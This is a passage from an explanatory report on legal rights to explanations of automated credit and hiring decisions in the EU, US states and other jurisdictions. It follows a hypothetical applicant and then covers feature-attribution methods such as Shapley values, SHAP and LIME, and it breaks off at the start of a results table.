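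A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract at 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. An Austrian court held in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it provided nothing further after losing. The information it had disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Vienna court responsible for enforcing the ruling saw clear indications that the company's account was untrue.

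That court appointed an expert to determine what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. Dun & Bradstreet was also to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. This is roughly the points table for Ana's scorecard, together with other applicants' results.

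The CJEU instead compared the language versions of the GDPR and found that the words for "meaningful" variously suggest that the information is useful, relevant, important or easy to understand, which it treated as complementary meanings. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The court then considered the purpose of the right. People who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively express their view or contest it, so Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. The ruling settled the 2017 debate against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, at least for decisions under Article 22.

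The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must enable the person to understand which of their data the controller used and how. The complexity of the system does not relieve the controller of this duty. The CJEU's interpretation binds courts throughout the EU, unlike the CFPB's withdrawn circular to the same effect.

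The controller can't just hand over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or describe every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The bank therefore could not meet its duty to Ana by sending her the model's weights or a complete record of the computations.

The CJEU added that the Vienna court could find it transparent enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it would give Ana more information about how to get the loan next time than a US notice has to contain. But the CJEU presented it only as an option, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says it "could in particular be appropriate".

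### Trade secrets, and who checks the explanation

If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

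When a bank uses a language model, the secret it cares about most may well be the prompt, since it contains the lending policy. The prompt might also be the most useful document for Ana, because it states the criteria in ordinary language. If an authority ordered the bank to show her the relevant lines, she could understand them. But the CJEU requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, and these may differ from the ones the bank told the model to apply.

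The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify that the explanation is true. The CJEU did not guarantee this, nor did it adopt the expert's list of comparison scores. Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at the result the operator received, including why that result differed from the one it reported to CK. If checking the explanation requires secrets or other people's data, the task falls first to an authority or a court. Neither could easily check a bank's account of a language model without expert help.

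Ana may find the general right of access more useful than any explanation for correcting an error in her file. Article 15 entitles her to the personal data the bank holds about her, so her copy should include the missed payment that belongs to somebody else. The CJEU treated this right as covering the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet had created. By the same reasoning, it should cover a language model's summary of Ana's letter, and perhaps any chain of thought about her that the bank keeps, subject to balancing against trade secrets. This right does not depend on automated decision-making, so it would help even when a model only prepares the file and a person decides.

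### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an effort to cut businesses' compliance costs. The Commission wanted to reword Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, and to make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would have helped banks, because it is otherwise debatable whether an automated decision is necessary when a loan officer could have decided Ana's application.

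In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft compromise in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change. The assessment was by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, which had opposed the change and welcomed the news. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next stage was negotiation with the other EU institutions, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The package was therefore not yet law, and Article 22 still applied in its original form. The negotiators could in principle revive the Commission's version.

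### The new right for borrowers

Borrowers have had a further right since 20 November 2026, when the new Consumer Credit Directive (EU) 2023/2225 began to apply. A directive takes effect through national legislation, so Ana would rely on the German law that implements it.

Article 18(8) applies when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their views and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision. Because the binding text uses the word "explanation", the dispute over recitals does not arise here.

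Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, stresses that the threshold is much lower in EU consumer credit law than in the GDPR. Consumer credit law only requires that automated processing be involved, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR requires a decision based "solely" on it, even after the broad interpretation in SCHUFA. The difference matters a great deal for language models because lenders mostly use them to prepare files for a person to decide on.

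| What the language model does | Does the GDPR require an explanation of the logic? | Does Article 18(8) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves or declines alone | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends, and officers nearly always agree | Yes, by the reasoning in SCHUFA | Yes |
| Summarises the letter for an officer who weighs the whole file | Doubtful | Yes |
| Drafts the refusal after an officer has assessed the file by hand | No | Probably not |

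The directive also limits what a lender may consider. Article 18(3) requires the assessment to be based on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. This information must be necessary and proportionate to the credit. A lender that puts three months of unedited bank statements into a language model may struggle to show that every line was necessary.

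The directive's weakness is that nobody knows yet how much an explanation has to contain. Górski lists possibilities that range from a bare statement that the lender used AI, through the data it considered and their effect in the particular case, to the mathematical formulas. The wording resembles the GDPR's closely enough that courts will probably borrow from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which case the bare statement would not suffice. (Górski would go further and require lenders to justify their refusals, and takes the directive to displace the explanation right in Article 86 of the AI Act for credit.)

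### Does EU law presuppose feature attribution?

A list of inputs with a number beside each arguably meets the requirement that a person be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how. According to Górski, the Advocate General who advised the CJEU in SCHUFA wanted explanations to include both the overall weights of the factors and the reasons for the particular result. An appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required only the overall weights. Overall weights could mislead Ana, since a model might rely mostly on income across all applicants and still have refused her because of her credit history. They also seem inadequate after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, because under that ruling the right to an explanation extends to the result.

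But the CJEU did not require feature attribution when it had the chance. The Vienna court asked whether a controller must disclose the input variables and "the influence of these parameters and input variables on the calculated rating", which is a close description of feature attribution. The CJEU reformulated the question and answered it in terms of procedure and principles. This suggests that the GDPR does not require a number for each input, though a bank may still offer attributions if Ana can understand them.

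An EU consumer protection rule for online marketplaces comes closer to requiring attribution. *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) quotes the rule, which requires marketplaces to disclose "the main parameters determining ranking" and "the relative importance of those parameters". The rule concerns how a ranking works in general, so it does not require an attribution in each case. The provisions on explanations in the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive contain no comparable wording.

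Regulators and researchers have interpreted the open wording in different ways. In guidance summarised by State and colleagues, the EU's data protection authorities recommended telling people what categories of data the controller uses, why they are relevant, how it builds a profile and how it uses that profile in the decision. A bank could do this without computing any attributions. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, consider counterfactuals and if-then rules, but prefer explanations that set out arguments for and against a conclusion. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) takes the Act to require certain properties of an explanation and ranks methods by how far they provide them. If attribution dominates in practice, it is probably because lenders already had the tools for it.

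State and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including Shapley values and contrastive examples, which describe a similar applicant who received a different result. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and the researchers could not say that any one method, including attribution methods such as Shapley values, complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would let a person exercise their rights. With nine completed questionnaires and six interviews, the study is weak evidence about lawyers in general, but the CJEU relied on the same criterion.

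EU law presupposes that the controller applied some principles and can find out which ones. This is easy with a scorecard. With a language model, the bank can easily describe the procedure: which documents it supplied, what instructions it gave, and whether an officer reviewed the answer. Identifying the principles is much harder. The prompt may include a rule that a short time in the current job counts against an applicant, but the output might have depended on the birth of Ana's son instead. Attribution could show that the sentence about her seven months without a job affected the output without showing how. Under US law, the lender need only name the factor, so the European duty is more demanding in this respect, even though it does not require the bank to rank anything.

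Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" explanation was concise and easy to understand, but apparently untrue. If the bank gave Ana a similar explanation that did not describe what the model actually did, it would be in breach, but she would need an authority or a court to establish that.

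## The EU AI Act and recent laws elsewhere

The GDPR entitles people to an explanation when a decision is automated or nearly so, and the Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to one. Neither does much to help a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who consulted a language model. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 to regulate AI according to its risks, partly fills this gap with a right to an explanation in Article 86. The European Commission's original proposal contained no such right. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to protect people's rights well enough. Negotiators later added the right.

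Suppose Ana applies for a job as an office manager in Germany. The employer uses a language model to rate every application from 0 to 100. Her cover letter mentions that she spent seven months without a job after her son's birth, and the model gives her 41. A recruiter looks at the rating and her CV, and rejects her.

### Article 86, phrase by phrase

Under the current text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right belongs to "any affected person" about whom a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the employer. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. A rating that the recruiter weighs alongside Ana's CV seems to be enough for Article 86, whereas under the GDPR she would have to show that the recruiter drew strongly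 on it.

Article 86 covers only systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. It excludes critical infrastructure, which Annex III also lists. Classification depends on the intended use, so the same language model can be high-risk when it rates job applicants but not when it translates a newsletter.

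Article 6(3) exempts some systems in these areas, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment. AlgoSoc warns that companies may use these exemptions to avoid their duties. Ana's employer might claim that the model only prepares for the recruiter's assessment. That argument should fail if the model rates her, because the Act denies the exemption to any system that profiles people. A model that only shortens cover letters is more likely to qualify. If it did, Ana would have no right under Article 86, even if she was rejected because of a bad summary. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

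The decision must also affect Ana significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The word "consider" means that if she believes the employer discriminated against her as a mother, she does not have to prove it before asking, which would be hard to do without an explanation.

If Ana meets these conditions, the employer owes her "clear and meaningful explanations", which must cover "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". The employer can describe this role without knowing how the model works internally. It can say that the model read her CV and letter and rated her 41, and that the recruiter saw the rating before opening the CV. Ana may learn a good deal from this description. For example, if the recruiter never invites anyone rated below 60, she learns that her rating decided the outcome.

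The employer must also explain "the main elements of the decision taken", a phrase the Act does not define. On a narrow reading, the main element is that Ana's rating was too low. That explanation would be nearly useless to her because it omits why the model's rating was 41. On a broader reading, the main elements include whatever lowered the rating. The preamble supports the broader reading by stating that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Still, the phrase does not require a number for each input, so Article 86 does not presuppose feature attribution.

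The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents more than 40 national consumer groups, interprets the right very broadly. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC argues that the explanation must include the purpose of the system, the specific personal data and other inputs, how the deployer used them and how it reached the outcome. BEUC reasons from the purpose of the right, as the CJEU did in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It argues that because Article 85 of the AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, an explanation should enable them to recognise a breach, such as ineffective human oversight or biased data. BEUC also wants guidelines that tell deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request.

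The argument from purpose is good, but BEUC overstates how closely the two laws match. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not mention logic. An employer could also explain its decision honestly and fully without revealing that the provider had trained the model on biased data, because the employer probably wouldn't know.

### Where another EU right takes over

Under Article 86(3), the right exists only to the extent that EU law does not otherwise provide for it, so Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit. This seems correct for Ana's loan but may not hold for every loan to an individual. A self-employed person who borrows for their business is not a consumer under the directive, but Annex III covers the creditworthiness of any natural person. If a loan officer genuinely weighs the model's output, the GDPR right may not apply either, and Article 86 would then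 provide the only right to an explanation.

BEUC also reads Article 86(3) to mean that Article 86 gives no right to an explanation where the GDPR already gives one. On that reading, Ana's rights against the employer depend on how closely the recruiter followed the rating. She can't know this until she receives an explanation, so she would be wise to cite both laws in her request.

AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to matter most when an algorithm contributes to a decision without determining it. For example, a public body might use software to pick out benefit claims that look fraudulent for officials to investigate. The GDPR right often would not cover these decisions, and the Consumer Credit Directive does not apply to them.

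### Outputs that a deployer can interpret

The employer can explain only what it can find out about the system. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe any capability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output.

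Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it if necessary.

Górski points out that both articles concern the relationship between provider and deployer, so Ana cannot use them to demand anything. They might not help the employer much either. Suppose the provider warns in the instructions that ratings of the same CV can vary by ten points from one run to the next, and that the model is unreliable on career breaks. A recruiter who knows this can interpret Ana's 41 sensibly, and perhaps ignore it, but still does not know why she got it. A provider could plausibly comply with Article 13 and still leave the employer unable to explain the main elements of its decision, at least on the broader reading of Article 86.

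### When the duties apply

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposed changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the Chapter III duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Articles 13 and 14 belong to that chapter, and the National Law Review lists systems for employment and credit assessment among those affected by the delay.

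Article 86 is in Chapter IX, under the heading "Remedies", and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus did not move the Act's general application date, except for provisions with their own dates, so Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Employers therefore owe explanations sixteen months before providers must build systems whose output employers can interpret.

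An employer could dispute this by arguing that nothing in Annex III counts as high-risk until December 2027, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them are in Chapter III. This argument is not very convincing, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and the legislators could have explicitly postponed Article 86. The employer may have a stronger argument under the transitional rule in Article 111, which exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date unless their design changes significantly.

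### When the deployer rents the model

Suppose the employer rents access to a general-purpose language model and writes its own prompt for rating applicants, instead of using a recruitment system that a provider built for the purpose. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer would then be both provider and deployer, and from December 2027 it would have to make sure that its own recruiters can interpret the output of a model it did not develop.

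The employer knows its prompt, Ana's documents, the rating and what the recruiter did with it. It does not have the model's weights or training data, and the supplier might change the model without telling the employer. Górski notes that when several companies share responsibility for a system, each may know little about the parts it does not control, for technical reasons or because of poor communication or trade secrets.

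The Act does entitle the employer to some documents. Article 53 requires companies that develop general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date and make it available to businesses that build systems on them. Annex XII specifies the contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and its acceptable use policy
- its version, architecture and number of parameters
- the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
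- the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected it

These duties have applied since August 2025, so the employer doesn't have to wait until December 2027 for them. But the documents describe the model in general, and the employer can't learn from them why Ana got 41. They also don't include the model's weights.

Article 25 could give the employer more, because it requires the company that supplied the original system to cooperate with the new provider and offer the information and technical access that could reasonably be expected. A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating in its terms of use that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. If it accepts high-risk uses, it must agree in writing with the employer on the information and access needed. A large bank could try to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, but a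 small employer would probably have to take the standard contract.

A decision is harder to explain once the supplier has withdrawn the version of the model that was used. If that happens in May and Ana asks in June about a rejection in March, the employer can still describe the model's role from its records, but it can no longer test how the old version would have treated a different letter. Testing the new version would not explain the March rejection. Article 53 requires the supplier to keep its documentation current, but not to warn every customer before a change or to keep old versions running.

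### Colorado's law and its unfinished rules

Colorado addresses model changes more directly. It passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before the law took effect. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) describes the two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit. The new act, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about employment, lending, housing, education, insurance, health care and public services. It covers a decision only if the technology's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

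Developers must give deployers the information they reasonably need to explain adverse outcomes, and must notify them of material updates, which can include changes to the model's parameters. Deployers must keep records for three years, and these may include version identifiers. Ana's employer could therefore find out which version of the model rated her, but the act does not require anyone to keep that version available.

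A company that sells a general-purpose model can avoid these duties much as it can in the EU. It must provide the documents only if someone marketed, configured or licensed the technology for such decisions, and the act largely excludes chatbots whose terms of use prohibit that use. The act also excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, translate or draft material for human review. If a model summarised Ana's loan application and omitted her return to work, she would have no claim under the Colorado act, whereas the EU's Consumer Credit Directive would cover the assessment.

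Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also explain the person's rights to correct data and request human review, and how to find out the developer, the version, and the types and sources of personal data used. The law does not list the reasons for the decision among these disclosures. It mentions "principal factors" only in its definition of human review, which requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand them, though not necessarily the weights.

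The state attorney general's August draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), would also require the notice to state the principal reasons for the decision specifically and accurately. A deployer that cannot explain them accurately would not comply. *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*, by the US employment law firm Fisher Phillips, concludes that employers could not use a tool in Colorado if its vendor can't supply the principal reasons for an individual output. The CFPB took much the same position on credit in its 2022 circular, since withdrawn.

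The August draft also requires a deployer that relied on an inference about someone to disclose the inference and the data behind it. Regulation B has no comparable rule. Suppose the model inferred from Ana's letter that she would often be absent to look after her son, and marked her down for it. "Employment history" would then be an incomplete reason, and the employer would have to disclose the inference about her absences if it could discover that the model had made it. The draft otherwise requires little. For example, it accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough, even if the deployer doesn't say whether either was too high or too low.

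The department published a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft went beyond the statute. The draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, since a recruiter may agree with the model for independent reasons. That is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, and Ana would find it much harder to prove that the recruiter relied on the rating. Crenshaw also opposed giving people their final scores on request, because somebody could use them to work out how the model operates.

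Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups, among others, pressed Colorado's attorney general on 26 October to reconsider the rules. The rules were not yet final, so the provisions on principal reasons could still change.

For loans, a federal adverse action notice satisfies the Colorado act's notice requirement if it also contains the information the act requires. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary, says that until 2030 companies get 60 days to fix a correctable violation before the attorney general can take action.

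### California, Minnesota, Quebec and South Korea

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business must tell people on request how the technology processed their information to generate an output, including the parameters and the output itself, and how the business used that output. This is close to the GDPR's "logic involved". But the rules apply only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer that relies on this exception may have to show that its recruiter knew what a rating of 41 meant, which could be difficult if a language model produced the rating.

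Minnesota's privacy act, in force since July 2025, comes closest to requiring a counterfactual explanation. If a company profiles someone for a decision with significant effects, that person may ask why the profiling led to the decision. "If feasible", the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision, and what they could do in future. They may review the data used and have the decision re-evaluated if the data was wrong. This would help Ana correct her file and plan her next application. But the act exempts banks and credit unions and does not protect people as job applicants, so she could not use it against the lender or the employer. It would be more likely to apply if she were applying to a large landlord.

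Since September 2023, Quebec's privacy law for businesses has required companies to disclose, on request, the personal information they used to make an automated decision and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" behind it. The company must also let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision. These rights apply only to decisions based exclusively on automated processing, so they would not help Ana if the recruiter exercised any real judgment. Quebec's legislators presumably used "parameters" to mean the settings or criteria that shaped the decision, not a language model's weights.

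South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats hiring and loan screening as high-impact uses of AI. Companies that offer such AI must have a plan for explaining the result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data, as far as technically possible. Neither the GDPR nor Regulation B contains that qualification, which a Korean company could invoke by arguing that nobody can yet reliably identify the criteria its language model used.

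### Which demands suit a language model

| Law | Factors or reasons | Data used | Logic | Changes that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | "Main elements" of the decision | Not mentioned | Only the system's role | No |
| Colorado act | Only in the draft rules | Types, categories and sources | Only the system's role | No |
| California rules | Perhaps, as "parameters" | Categories, before use | Yes | No |
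| Minnesota act | The reason for the result | Yes | No | Yes, if feasible |
| Quebec act | Principal factors | Yes | "Parameters" | No |
| South Korean act | Main criteria | Overview of training data | Partly, through the criteria | No |

The data is the easiest thing for an employer to disclose, provided it keeps a copy of everything it gave the model. The system's role is almost as easy to describe, since the employer designed the procedure. But a list of data would include Ana's letter whether the letter had ruined her chances or made no difference.

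Minnesota's requirement also suits a language model fairly well, because a company with access to the same version of the model can change an application, run it again and see whether the result changes. But the applicant may not be able to make the change that reverses the result. And if Ana would have passed without mentioning her son's birth, advising her to leave it out next time would be a poor answer to a complaint about discrimination.

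Factors and logic are much harder to provide, because the employer has to find out what influenced the rating. Quebec expressly requires this, and California comes close by requiring an account of how the technology processed the person's information. Under the Colorado act as passed, the employer could answer Ana almost entirely from its own records. It would have to find out why the model gave her a 41 only if the attorney general's final rules require it to give the principal reasons.

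## How feature attribution turns a credit score into reasons

Lenders that use conventional credit models already have a standard way to find the reasons for a refusal. They use feature attribution, which compares the refused applicant with a baseline applicant or group and, on a scorecard, requires only subtraction.

Suppose Ana applies to a second US lender. This lender's scorecard uses different factors from the first one's, and the lender approves anyone with at least 160 points.

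| Factor | Ana's points | Average applicant's points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Card utilisation | 25 | 40 | −15 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| Income stability | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| Total | 145 | 180 | −35 |

Card utilisation is the share of Ana's credit limits that she has used. Her score is 15 points below the pass mark and 35 points below the average applicant's. Compared with that average, she loses 20 points on payment history, 15 on card utilisation and 5 on length of credit history, and gains 5 on income stability. The lender would therefore list payment history, card utilisation and length of credit history as its reasons, in that order. Income stability can't be a reason for refusing her, because it raised her score.

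The commentary to Regulation B describes this comparison and another, which uses applicants who only just passed. Suppose those applicants average 42 points for payment history, 38 for card utilisation, 32 for length of history and 49 for income stability. Ana is then 13 points behind on card utilisation and only 2 behind on payment history, so card utilisation becomes the main reason. Both lists are accurate, but the first compares Ana with applicants in general and the second with people who barely got a loan.

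### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. In credit, inputs take the place of players, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. The lender starts with the baseline's record and switches its inputs to Ana's values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the score. The change may depend on which inputs the lender has already switched, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

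φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have Ana's values and the others have the baseline's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The Shapley values of all the inputs add up to the difference between Ana's score and the baseline's.

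A scorecard is additive, so the total is g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), where gᵢ gives the points for factor i. Switching factor i from the baseline's value bᵢ to Ana's value aᵢ changes the total by gᵢ(aᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ), whatever the other factors are. This change is the same in every order, so it equals the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value. If the lender repeats the calculation with every applicant as the baseline and averages the results, it gets Ana's points for the factor minus the applicants' average. This is the same as Regulation B's comparison with all applicants, so the Shapley values of Ana's four factors are −20, −15, −5 and +5.

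Feature attribution probably appeals to lenders partly because a lender that replaces its scorecard with machine learning can keep a calculation that agrees with the regulation's own example for simple scores. But the two agree only when the score is additive, and much of the extra accuracy of machine learning comes from combinations of factors that a scorecard ignores.

### When factors interact

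Suppose a model takes off 10 points for a late payment alone, 10 for high card utilisation alone, and 40 for both together. Ana has both, and the baseline applicant has neither. If the lender starts from the baseline and adds the late payment first, the late payment accounts for 10 of the points lost and card utilisation for the other 30. If the lender adds card utilisation first, these numbers swap. A factor's Shapley value is its average across the two orders, so each factor gets a loss of (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points.

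Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) proposed this kind of averaging for adverse action notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. A simpler method, "drop one", removes one factor at a time and measures the change. Ana lost 40 points, and removing either factor reduces that loss to 10, so "drop one" gives each factor 30 points. The total is then 60, which is 20 more than she lost.

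Suppose the baseline applicant also has high card utilisation but no late payment. High utilisation has already taken 10 points off this applicant's score, so the gap to Ana is 30 points. Because both applicants have high utilisation, it accounts for none of the gap, and the late payment accounts for all 30 points. Ana's notice would no longer mention card utilisation, even though her record and the model have not changed.

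Nair and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to the lender. They say lenders commonly compare everyone with a profile that has close to the best value on every input, and suggest that something like the median might be more reasonable. The lender could also use the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, which would show the smallest change that would lead to approval. They warn that this baseline may be hard to explain to customers because it differs between applicants.

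Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters. They simulated credit applications, trained a model built from decision trees and set it to refuse the riskiest 20%. They then compared each refused applicant with 50 who had only just passed, chosen either at random or because the model's trees sorted them most like the refused applicant. The leading reason differed between the two methods for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed the leading reason for only about 7%, so the baseline mattered much more than the model's errors.

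In one case, the applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and had used 53% of their card limits. The randomly drawn group had also used 53% on average, so card use contributed almost nothing and late payments were the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments but had used only 27% of their limits on average, so card use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was extreme, and their data were simulated, so they cannot show how often real lenders would see such a change. But both groups had only just passed, and the commentary gives a lender no obvious reason to prefer either.

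The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file ranked second among the adverse factors when the applicant was compared with the random group. The researchers had deliberately made newer files less risky when card use was high. A notice citing "length of credit history" would have described the model accurately but confused the applicant.

### SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients

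With four factors, a lender needs the scores of only 16 combinations to compute exact Shapley values, but each additional factor doubles that number. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the general problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast for every model as factors are added. Models built from decision trees are an exception, because an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to compute the values quickly.

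TreeSHAP is part of SHAP, a family of methods and software that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 and many lenders now use. SHAP usually averages over many records instead of using a single baseline. To save time, the software often fills in the inputs it has not yet switched as if they were independent of the others. This can produce impossible records, such as a card balance of 9,000 dollars with a credit limit of 5,000 and a utilisation of 20%. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that this distorts the values SHAP assigns to correlated inputs. If a model uses both a protected characteristic and a proxy for it, such as race and ZIP code, SHAP may divide the effect between them and obscure the source of the discrimination.

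LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, generates many records that resemble Ana's, has the model score them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the closest records the most weight. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Nair and colleagues object that the formula describes the model only near Ana's record, and the approved applicant the lender compares her with may have a very different record.

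Integrated gradients suits models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs, such as neural networks. It follows a straight line from the baseline b to the applicant a and adds up how sensitive the output f is to each input along the way:

IGᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(a − b)) dt

The results also add up to the whole difference in output. In a smooth version of the late-payment example, the penalty is 10x₁ + 10x₂ + 20x₁x₂, where both inputs run from 0 to 1. The penalty's sensitivity to the late payment rises from 10 to 30 along the line and averages 20, the same as the Shapley value.

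### From inputs to reason codes

A model may have hundreds of inputs, but a notice should list only a few reasons. Lenders therefore sort inputs into groups and attach a standard phrase, or reason code, to each group. Payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late might all fall under "recent delinquency". Sudjianto and Burakov keep card balance, credit limit and utilisation together, because any two determine the third.

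Upstart adds up the SHAP values of the inputs in each group, but Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this sum generally differs from the Shapley value of the group treated as a single unit. Suppose a model takes off 30 points only if three inputs are all unfavourable, and two of them belong to the same group. Each input gets 10 points, so the pair gets 20 and the third input gets 10. If the lender instead treats the pair as one unit, the pair and the third input get 15 each. When values are summed, adding another input that measures late payments could therefore move that group up the ranking even if the applicant paid no later.

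Grouping also makes it unclear which input the lender should name. A large value for the card group may come from a high balance or a low limit, and these call for different advice. Upstart checks each message against the applicant's own figures, which helps, but this cannot recover how much each input contributed to the model's score.

### FinRegLab's tests on lending models

The best public evidence on whether these tools work for credit comes from FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research centre, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to build models that predict credit card default from credit bureau records for 2009 to 2017. One of the simpler models was a logistic regression with 44 inputs. Its weights can be inspected, like those of a traditional credit model, but it was probably more complex than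 the models lenders used before machine learning. The complex models included a neural network and a model built from decision trees, each with 652 inputs.

The researchers took 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Five companies used their own tools to identify the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers devised two indirect tests. In the first, they found another applicant with closely matching values for the four inputs and checked whether the model refused that person too. If the model accepted many of these matches, the tool had missed something important. In the second, they changed the four inputs, usually in the applicant's favour, and checked whether the model then approved the application.

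| Models and tools | Matching applicants accepted (lower is better) | Refused applicants approved after the change (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
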